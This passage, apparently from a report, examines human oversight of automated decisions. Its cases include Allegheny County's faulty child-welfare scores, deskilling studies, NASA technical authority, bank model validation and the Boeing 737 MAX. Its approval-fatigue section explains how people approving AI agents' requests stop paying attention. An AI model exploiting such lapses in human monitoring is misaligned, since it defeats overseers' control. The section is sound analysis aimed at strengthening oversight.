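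To find p, someone has to establish what the right result would have been, which is often hard because the decision itself affects what happens next. A Polish job-seeker in the third profile got almost no help. If he was still out of work a year later, the score looked correct, although a training course might have led to a job. In Spain, police protection may prevent an assault that a high score correctly predicted, which makes the score look wrong. If the authorities keep a prisoner inside, no one can observe whether he would have stayed out of trouble. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a risk score. A woman with a 14 percent chance of further violence may suffer it even if the estimate was right, so an agency has to compare groups of similar cases. Benefits claims are easier to check because there is usually a correct amount, which investigators can establish for a random sample.

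### Allegheny County: when the score was wrong by accident

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, unintentionally created a better test. In August 2016, it began giving call screeners at its child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20 for each call about possible abuse or neglect. The score predicted how likely the children were to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call, and screeners used it to help decide whether to send someone to investigate. If any child's score for risk of removal was 18 or higher, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

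The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of its inputs, mainly by returning zeros where the records held other values. Most scores were nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener had seen and the decision the screener had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch, and excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate.

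Screeners and their supervisors sent 66 percent of all flagged calls for investigation, and 57 percent of those flagged only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those with a higher true score for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. They sent calls that should have had a mandatory flag for investigation at much the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

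The study also has what the Polish and Spanish figures lack, an outcome recorded by somebody else. After an investigation, a social worker who had visited the family decided whether it needed services. In the same band of scores, the social workers accepted more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and 15 percent of the others. The screeners had picked out families whom their colleagues, on the spot, also thought needed help. (For families they turned away, no such record exists.)

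Call screeners took some account of the software. Calls that deserved a mandatory flag went to investigation 58 percent of the time before the launch and 71 percent afterwards, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45 percent. But the screeners may never have noticed that particular scores were wrong. A screener who gave some weight to both the score and her own reading of the file would have ended up closer to the true score than the displayed score was, even without suspecting a fault.

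She could do this because she didn't have to rely on the score alone. She had heard the call or read the report of it, and she could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history because the fault had corrupted only the data the model received. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had only the image that the AI had supposedly read, and a Polish counsellor had five minutes and a list of tick-boxes. The Allegheny screeners had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both the additional information and the earlier experience important, but they couldn't test the effect of either because they were studying past events they didn't control.

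A comparison with Poland suggests that paperwork doesn't fully explain low override rates. Getting a supervisor's approval takes at least as much effort as typing a justification, yet Allegheny staff declined 34 percent of flagged calls, while Polish counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. Part of the gap is due to the nature of the work. The county could investigate fewer than half of its calls, so staff had to decline the rest, and a screener could have good reasons, such as a recent visit to the same family, to decline an investigation even if the score was accurate. The supervisors also deserve some of the credit, since a flagged call could be dropped only if two people agreed.

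The screeners still investigated 57 percent of the families whose mandatory flag was a mistake, and correcting individual cases apparently never led them to the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted it if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might equally have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records. A county that relied on its screeners alone would have gone on producing wrong scores, so managers also need system reviews to find faults such as a database query that returns zeros.

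*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is much more pessimistic about human checking. It surveys 41 policies that call for such checking and concludes that the vast majority of research shows people can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies give agencies false confidence in poor systems. The Allegheny results show that people sometimes can. However, they are quite consistent with Green's proposal that, before adopting a system, an agency should have to produce evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Allegheny got such evidence only because its software broke and it let outsiders study the consequences.

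### Bainbridge's ironies

If the screeners' earlier training protected those families, the protection may not last, because staff who joined after August 2016 never had to decide without a score. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operators keep the tasks he couldn't automate, and must now also monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. Even a well-motivated operator can concentrate for at most about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the designer installed a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, the operator also cannot check each decision, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

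Taking over is even harder. Skills fade when people don't use them, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. Someone who controls a process by hand also keeps track of its state, while a person called in at the last minute has to work it out from scratch. She is called in because something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than manual operators needed on an ordinary day. Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She drew from this her best-known irony, that the most successful automation, which needs human help least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

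Not all of this applies to office work. A pilot may have seconds to work out what an aircraft is doing, while a caseworker who doubts a score can put the file aside until morning, so losing track of the current situation matters less to her. Losing skill matters just as much, as does the question of where new experts will come from. Bainbridge argued from what was known about memory and attention and did not measure any operator's decline, so the argument needs testing on people who work with AI.

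### Endoscopists and programmers

The most widely discussed test of whether reviewers keep their skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without. The researchers compared only unaided examinations, from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648.

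A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including the AI-assisted ones, so the doctors were much busier. The AI-assisted examinations found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without AI in the first period. If the only change had been that doctors lost skill and the AI made up for it, one would expect the assisted rate to be higher. Fatigue or a healthier group of patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

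Three months is also a short time for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to do one. She may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and looked less carefully on days when it was missing. The effect on the patient is the same, but a manager would respond differently, because a warning might restore attention within days, while rebuilding skill would take practice.

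A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence on the related question of whether people acquire a skill in the first place. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half of them with access to an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance.

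Reviewers of AI-written code need to be able to find faults, so the result supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation better than the endoscopy study supports her worry about the present one. But scores varied considerably with how engineers used the assistant. Those who had it write the code for them did worst, while those who asked it to explain things, or asked questions and then wrote the code themselves, did about as well as people working without it. The quiz came right after the tasks and tested people on their first hour with something new, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered later, or whether experienced engineers forget what they already know.

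The Allegheny records, by contrast, suggest that screeners kept their skill, at least for a while. For up to 17 months after the score was introduced, experienced screeners' decisions still tracked the true risk more closely than the displayed risk. But the researchers pooled those months, so a slow decline within them would not show.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents have brought a new version of the watching problem. An agent on a long task may repeatedly ask permission to run a command, change a file or send a message. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who receive such requests all day stop paying attention to what they are approving, which they call approval fatigue. The user is trying to finish her own work while supervising the agent, and each refusal delays the work. To judge a request properly, she would have to follow the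 agent's plan, what it has done so far and what might go wrong next, but agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's stated plan to predict what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. Drawing on Bainbridge's argument, they also claim that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper assembles earlier studies and developers' accounts of their own boredom, but it doesn't measure how quickly people's attention to approvals declines or how many harmful requests they approve as a result. Approval logs alone couldn't provide those numbers, because someone who approves 99 percent of an agent's requests may not be paying attention, or the agent may rarely make harmful requests.

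They want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important points and make it easier for a person to catch up on what an agent has been doing. They also want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their knowledge of the work itself. Most of this is plausible, but little of it has been tried on agents. Sending reviewers fewer requests would probably help most, provided that someone with technical knowledge decides which ones can safely go through without human review.

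A benefits manager could test for a loss of skill with a better-controlled version of the endoscopy comparison. Before the score goes live, each caseworker would decide a few dozen settled claims without it, then repeat the exercise with different settled claims every six months. Some caseworkers would start using the score later than others and serve as a comparison group, since a busy winter or a rule change would affect both groups. If only the early users get worse, the software is the likely cause. The exercise would also give them back some of the practice they had lost. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if their employers rejected that idea.

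## How safety-critical industries place technical staff beside managers

In most offices, the manager largely decides whether to employ people like the two analysts and whether to listen to them. Some older industries give managers less choice, usually because an accident or heavy losses exposed what managers had not understood. American nuclear plants must have an engineer on duty to advise the person running the control room, and British ones must keep enough experts of their own to judge their contractors' work. NASA pays some of its engineers from a separate budget so that they can object to a project's decisions. Large American banks have specialists test the models their colleagues build.

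### An engineer in the control room

During the accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators on duty did not realise it. The supervisor of the next shift suspected the valve more than two hours after it had opened, according to *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992), a study by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

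The NRC responded by creating the post of shift technical advisor. According to Doane (2021), *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*, every plant from January 1980 had to have someone on duty with a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and with training in how that plant behaves in an accident. The advisor helps the shift supervisor work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Advisors have no duty to operate the controls or command the crew, so if they think the supervisor is making a mistake, they can only say so.

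The NRC meant the post to be temporary, until plants had better-qualified supervisors and better-designed control rooms. It never specified how much better they had to be, and every operating power reactor in the country still had an advisor when Doane wrote in 2021.

In 1985, the NRC let plants choose between a dedicated advisor and a senior operator with the necessary degree who did both jobs, and it preferred the second option. The obvious objection to combining the roles is that the crew needs the senior operator to help run the plant in an emergency, which leaves nobody free to stand back and think. Jesse Ebersole had raised a related worry in ACRS (1984), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that otherwise endorsed combining the roles. He admitted that some of the "new, green" advisors might do more harm than good, but he wanted somebody in the room with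 a different perspective. He cited the Air Florida jet that had hit a bridge in Washington, a crash he thought a third person in the cockpit would have prevented.

Staff at the NRC (1984) telephoned the crash investigator, who told them that a third crew member would not have prevented the crash. They conceded that an operator in a dual role would find it harder to take an independent view, but they expected such a person to know the plant better and the crew to accept that person's advice more readily. David Ward, another member of the committee, compared a separate engineer in an emergency to a "back-seat driver". He wanted shift supervisors to have engineering degrees themselves, with an engineering department on call to support them.

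The commissioners also disagreed about the value of a degree, and Thomas Roberts dissented over academic credentials. The advisory committee had called a degree necessary but not sufficient. According to the NRC's *Issue 134*, the Commission told its staff in 1986 to prepare a rule requiring every new senior operator to have a degree, then withdrew the proposal in 1989.

### How the advisors fared

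Between 1990 and 1992, NRC staff studied 17 emergencies and near-emergencies, usually by spending one to three days at the plant and interviewing the people involved.

At the Dresden plant in Illinois, where a relief valve had stuck open, the supervisor who normally directed the control room was also the technical advisor. When the emergency began, this supervisor handed command to a more senior colleague and spent much of the time telephoning the authorities. The colleague made a mistake about opening some steam valves, and nobody challenged it. Because one person held both posts, the crew lost its usual supervisor and still had no advisor free to help.

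At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, by contrast, an engineer who happened to be in the control room on other business remembered an NRC notice about a similar kind of accident and corrected the operators' mistaken reasoning. The study also cites the psychologist James Reason, who drew on simulated emergencies in which operators never noticed their own wrong diagnoses but people who came to the problem fresh did. Someone who has followed the crew's reasoning all along is likely to share its mistakes, which is an example of the correlated errors discussed earlier.

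However, having a dedicated advisor did not guarantee a good response. At Crystal River in Florida, an advisor was helping to work out why pressure in the reactor was falling, but a manager who had come in to oversee the restart suggested closing a valve on the faulty line. The crew also declared the emergency late, although both the advisor and the manager were there. The NRC staff described their analysis as essentially expert opinion. They had not chosen the events at random, so their cases show how the post can help or fail but not how often it does either.

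A May 1991 survey suggests that many advisors were badly placed to help. Partlow (1992), in *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, enclosed the results with a letter to the Vermont Yankee plant. Thirty-two reactors relied only on operators who doubled as advisors, and 79 had dedicated advisors. At 20 of the 79, the advisor was on call, generally with ten minutes to reach the control room, and some plants provided a bed. Many plants trained advisors separately from the crews they would have to persuade, and at several plants staff seemed to have little confidence in them. Advisors at some plants reported to managers outside the operations department. NRC staff thought this might make the advisors more objective but could also make crews less willing to accept them.

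Vermont Yankee used its advisor as leader of the fire brigade. NRC staff objected that a fire might cause the very accident the advisor was supposed to assess, but took no action while they reviewed the whole policy. The NRC's *Issue 175* records that the staff later studied staffing at seven plants and found too little basis for new requirements.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the advisors reduced errors. The Commission said in 1989 that the post had "proven to be a worthwhile addition", but it had no plants without advisors for comparison, because the requirement had applied to every plant from the same date. Operators' training, emergency procedures and control-room displays also improved during the 1980s, so a fall in errors over those years would be weak evidence that the advisors helped.

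### What it took to remove the post

NuScale, which designs small reactors, asked the NRC to approve a control room without an advisor. Under its plan, three licensed operators would run up to 12 reactors. The NRC's staff agreed, and Doane explains why.

The staff first asked what an advisor does in an emergency. Much of the job is monitoring a few critical safety functions, such as whether the reactor is still being cooled, by combining readings from different instruments. NuScale's displays do this continuously and show the operators which procedure to use. The reactors are also designed to stay safe for at least 72 hours without operator action, which would give the operators time to call for help. A second senior operator would be on the shift to assist the supervisor. The staff checked the displays by watching crews use them in validation tests, where the crews assessed the safety functions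 well within the time allowed.

The NRC's newer licensing rules go further in this direction. According to the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, plants licensed under these rules must explain how an engineer who knows the plant will be available to the crew if something happens that procedures and training do not cover. Each plant can propose its own arrangement.

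To remove its analysts on similar terms, a benefits agency would have to list what they do, show that something else does it, and test the remaining staff on a failing system before the analysts left. It would probably fail at the second step, because a faulty scoring system keeps withholding money if staff do nothing, whereas NuScale's reactor stays safe without operator action.

### Knowing enough to buy

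The engineer who advises a shift supervisor works at the plant, but much of the knowledge that managers need is in other companies. British nuclear regulation therefore expects the licence holder for a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer". It may hire contractors, but it must have enough knowledge of its own to understand what it needs, specify the work, oversee it and decide whether to accept the result.

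A company can contract out so much work that none of its remaining staff can tell good work from bad. In 1998, government inspectors audited Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, and found that reorganisation and heavy use of contractors had left the operator's technical base too weak for its main task, decommissioning the site.

*Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats the intelligent customer as part of the core capability that a licensee needs to stay in control of safety. The ONR accepts "embedded" contractors in this role as well as employees, if they have gone through the licensee's own training and checks and work under its arrangements and in its culture. That is a sensible view of competence, but an embedded contractor may not be independent if she has to judge work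 by her own firm.

The same core capability includes the design authority, the part of the organisation that knows why the plant's design is safe and keeps that knowledge current for the life of the plant. Without it, an engineer may replace a pump with a better one without learning that the safety case depended on some property of the old pump. At the benefits agency, the equivalent would be someone who knows which claims the supplier trained the model on, why the flag appears at 70, and which changes to the benefit rules would make either choice unsound. The agency cannot rely on the supplier to keep this knowledge, because suppliers merge and staff leave.

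These experts report to the licensee's own managers, and their main power is to advise against accepting a contractor's work. The site licence gives this arrangement some protection against cost-cutting, because it requires the company to keep adequate staff and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. Before cutting the team, a manager has to consider what the company would no longer be able to judge.

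There appears to be no study of whether licensees with stronger in-house knowledge accept faulty work less often. The case for the intelligent customer rests on reasoning and on examples such as Dounreay. It is still strong, because a licensee without that knowledge cannot judge the quality of the work even after buying it.

### A separate budget and chain of command

An expert on a manager's own staff may hesitate to oppose her. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent authority over the shuttle's technical requirements. Under this proposal, programme managers could no longer waive a requirement themselves. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

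NASA first gave technical authority to individual specialists chosen by its chief engineer, then in 2006 spread it through the engineering organisations at its centres. There are now separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They work alongside a project daily, but the project does not pay them and they have their own reporting line to the top of the agency. A project manager needs their approval to depart from a requirement they are responsible for, and their agreement to decisions that leave a significant safety risk. If they refuse, the dispute goes to the next level up and can go as high as NASA's administrator. The project manager remains responsible for the outcome.

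A shuttle launch in July 2006 showed how far this power extends. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying, because insulating foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their objections and decided to launch. The two officials chose not to appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely, but that does not settle who was right about the risk. The arrangement ensured that Griffin, who had the authority to stop the launch, knew what his senior experts thought and had to take responsibility for overruling them.

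No published evaluation appears to show that technical authorities have reduced NASA's errors. Such an evaluation would be hard to do because NASA flies few crewed missions and each differs a lot from the last.

### Effective challenge in banks

The closest parallel to a benefits score is a bank's credit model, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. In April 2011, two federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance on the losses that wrong or misused models can cause. They called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limitations and get them corrected.

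Under the 2011 guidance, validators, the staff who test models, needed the right incentives and enough influence, as well as knowledge, to challenge a model. In general, they were not supposed to have built the model or to have a stake in its approval. The bank's control staff were to have authority to restrict the model's use, and banks were to review each model at least once a year. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

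The three agencies rescinded that guidance and several related documents on 17 April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge. The challengers should have appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. They should normally test a model before its first use, then keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank should do the same for models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

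But the new guidance is less demanding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticize a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before anyone has validated it if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and perhaps restricts its use.

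The Federal Reserve now says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises it. This change matters particularly to managers without technical knowledge, who can't easily judge rigour but can see who built the model, who tested it and who decides the bonuses of both. Managers can use this structure as a rough sign of good checking, although a separate validation department can still approve models with little scrutiny.

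The guidance also leaves out some of the software that most needs checking. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them and, according to KPMG, plan to ask for information about such models. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A points table like the one in Polish job centres might therefore fall outside the guidance, depending on how its designers chose the points.

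It is unclear whether effective challenge has made banks' models more accurate. The agencies based the revision on supervisory experience and industry comments, and no study appears to have compared model errors at banks with strong and weak validation. Banks may be the best place for such a study, because they have thousands of models and eventually learn which borrowers repaid.

### Independence, closeness and the power to stop work

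The four arrangements give the technical staff very different positions.

| Arrangement | Who holds the knowledge | Whom they answer to | Closeness to the work | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift technical advisor | An engineer, or a senior operator in a dual role | The shift supervisor during an emergency | In the control room or minutes away | Nothing directly |
| Intelligent customer | The licensee's own experts, including embedded contractors | The licensee's managers | Follow the contractor's work from specification to delivery | Acceptance of the work, if managers take their advice |
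| NASA technical authority | Engineers and specialists in safety and health | Their own chain of command | Work alongside the project | Waivers and risky decisions, unless a higher level overrules them |
| Effective challenge | Validators with expertise in models | Depends on the bank | Review before use and at intervals afterwards | Use of the model, if the bank gives them that power |

In the nuclear cases, independence from the crew conflicts with closeness to its work. The on-call advisor brings a fresh view but may not know the plant's current state, while the operator in a dual role knows the plant but may be too busy to question what the crew is doing. NASA's approach suggests that this conflict is partly avoidable, because an engineer can work with a project every day while being paid from outside it. Even with separate pay, she may come to share the project team's assumptions.

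How much power to give the expert depends largely on how much harm a delay would do. In a reactor emergency, two people giving orders could be worse than one person making a mistake, so it makes sense that the advisor only advises. A launch or a new credit model can usually wait, and so can most changes to a benefits score, as long as the agency can pay claims another way in the meantime.

What happens when the expert and the manager do not agree also matters. At NASA, a requirement stands until the technical authority approves a waiver or a more senior official overrules its refusal. At the benefits agency, the score stays in use until the manager suspends it. The agency could reverse this by making approval lapse each quarter unless an analyst who had no part in building the system signs a renewal. The manager could still overrule a refusal, but only in writing, and her own superior would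 see it.

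## Accident investigations: technical warnings that did not change the decision

NASA's rules ensure that a specialist's objection reaches someone senior. Accident investigators have documented what happens in organisations without such a guarantee, often from internal emails and meeting notes. Their reports suggest that a technical warning can fail in four ways: nobody raises it, it never reaches the people who decide, they don't understand it, or they understand it and overrule it. All four seem to have played some part in the approval of Boeing's aircraft during the 2010s.

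### What the software did

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how the aircraft was approved. Congressional staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records for the report.

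The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times. Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

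In Boeing's first design for the MAX, the MCAS software could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Hours after its managers approved the change, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

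Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a familiar stabiliser fault and respond within four seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem on another flight. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the stabiliser's power, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew never learned about it.

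### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

The FAA must approve every new airliner, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Regulators in other countries do this too, because the engineers who designed an aircraft know it best. At the time of the MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, whom the FAA called authorized representatives. According to an expert panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, the FAA office overseeing these representatives had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

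Each representative acted for the FAA but was paid by Boeing. Under an older system, individual engineers with delegated powers had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the system used for the MAX, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This spared the FAA many queries, but the expert panel found that it also kept concerns from reaching the agency. The FAA could still formally refuse approval, but in practice much of that authority passed to Boeing, which was seeking the approval.

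### Where the warnings stopped

Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds as early as 2012. In a simulator, one test pilot dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. The House Transportation Committee identified four representatives who knew about the slow response. It found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA, though no rule required them to do so.

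In December 2015, an engineer who was also a representative asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS counteracting his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same engineer saw in the flight data that MCAS's repeated action was making the aircraft oscillate, and he recommended investigating through Boeing's formal problem-reporting process.

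When one engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either of the flights that crashed. Another email described the problem as probably not a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is close to what happened on both flights.

On 22 June 2016, participants in a review meeting agreed on a small adjustment to deal with the repeated activation, which they thought violated no real requirement. They decided that false sensor readings did not justify a redesign, because other systems would react to the fault and MCAS would have little effect in comparison. The representative did not take his concerns to the FAA. Boeing later told the committee that the company's technical experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage the problem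 with well-understood techniques.

Most of the reassurance came from other engineers rather than managers, and the representative may have accepted it. A rule requiring him to report unresolved disagreements might have made no difference, because his colleagues had answered his question and the disagreement would have counted as resolved. The FAA would have needed to hear about the question as well as the answer. In the benefits agency, an analyst might likewise drop a doubt about the scoring system after the supplier's engineers explained it away, and the manager would never know about it.

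Information also failed to reach the right people inside the FAA. Its test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in test flights, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times. Even if it did, telling some FAA staff did not inform the people whose decisions depended on it.

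Seniority and technical training did not guarantee understanding either. The committee concluded that the chief project engineer for the MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A chief engineer on a new airliner cannot examine every system himself, so he depended on his staff much as the benefits manager depends on hers.

### When managers overruled the regulator's experts

FAA specialists did object to other Boeing designs, and their managers sided with the company. One dispute concerned the MAX's rudder cable. Federal rules require designers to limit the damage that fragments of a broken engine can do. In 1989, such fragments severed the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, which crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a plan for showing that the MAX's cable met the rule. In January 2017, an expert panel found that the plan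 fell short of the minimum level of safety, and a review board agreed. The responsible office replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and closed the matter.

The committee says that FAA managers overruled 18 of the agency's own technical experts, though its breakdown lists 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot. That is still a lot of informed people to overrule without what the committee calls a substantive rebuttal. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the managers understood the objection and had a good answer to it or never engaged with it.

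Another dispute was about copper foil that protected the fuel tanks of Boeing's 787 from lightning. On 22 February 2019, the FAA's Boeing office refused to let the company leave the foil out. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. By then Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and an FAA official told the committee's staff that this put managers under great pressure to approve the change. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he had not heard of the dispute until the committee raised it that November. At NASA, by contrast, the administrator heard his experts' objections before he decided to launch in 2006.

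Neither the cable nor the foil contributed to the MAX crashes, so the crashes don't show who was right about them. An earlier dispute over the 787's lithium batteries provides better evidence. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had wanted a steel container around the batteries to contain a fire. Managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who accepted the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and later required a steel container.

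The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members did not endorse it. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes* quotes the senior Republican, Sam Graves, complaining that the investigation had begun by concluding that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there". Readers should probably give more weight to the emails and meeting notes in the report than to its claims about motives. The expert panel and the Transportation Department's inspector general also support its main findings on delegation and poor communication. The Senate Commerce Committee later reported that Boeing and the FAA had ignored or sidelined engineers, but its report also drew partly on Collins, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

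### Surveys of engineers under pressure

Several surveys of Boeing's representatives give a rough idea of how many engineers felt unable to speak freely, which a few well-documented disputes can't show. The House committee obtained the 2016 survey from a whistleblower. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022) compares the 2019 and 2022 surveys, and the 2021 figure comes from Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*.

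| Survey | People who answered | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences if they reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | About 600 of 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| FAA, 2021 | A small sample | 35%, including problems with transparency | Not given |
| Outside firm for Boeing, 2022 | About 710 of 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

Aviation Week warns against directly comparing the 2019 figure with the much lower 2022 one, because Boeing ran the earlier survey itself and an outside firm ran the later one with questions developed with the FAA. Boeing also seems to have been able to sort the later survey's answers by location and job, which may have made some people less frank. Even so, nearly a quarter of those who answered in 2022 were worried about retaliation, more than the share who reported any interference. A company that counted only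 formal complaints would probably underestimate the problem.

Knowing how to report undue pressure doesn't appear to be enough. Boeing's chief executive told the committee that 97 percent of respondents to the 2016 survey understood the process for doing so.

The FAA's own staff had similar doubts. Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor surveyed all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 (25 percent) replied. Of those, 49 percent believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. In the aircraft certification service, 56 percent thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but even if nobody else believed that the agency would fail to address safety concerns, those who said so would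 make up about one in eight of the organisation's employees. Seventy-one percent of respondents believed that their front-line manager supported safety, so the problem seemed to lie higher up in the agency.

None of these surveys shows how often pressure changed a technical judgement, because engineers who feel pressured may still refuse to sign, and those who have long gone along with a schedule may no longer notice the pressure.

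A law that Congress passed in 2020 was meant, among other things, to repair the connection between representatives and the FAA. It requires the agency to assign advisers with suitable expertise to representatives at the largest manufacturers, and by 2022 every representative at Boeing had at least one named contact at the agency. Draft FAA guidance called for annual surveys on interference. In 2022, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years instead of the usual five. Boeing changed its reporting lines so that engineers answered to the chief engineer, according to Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*.

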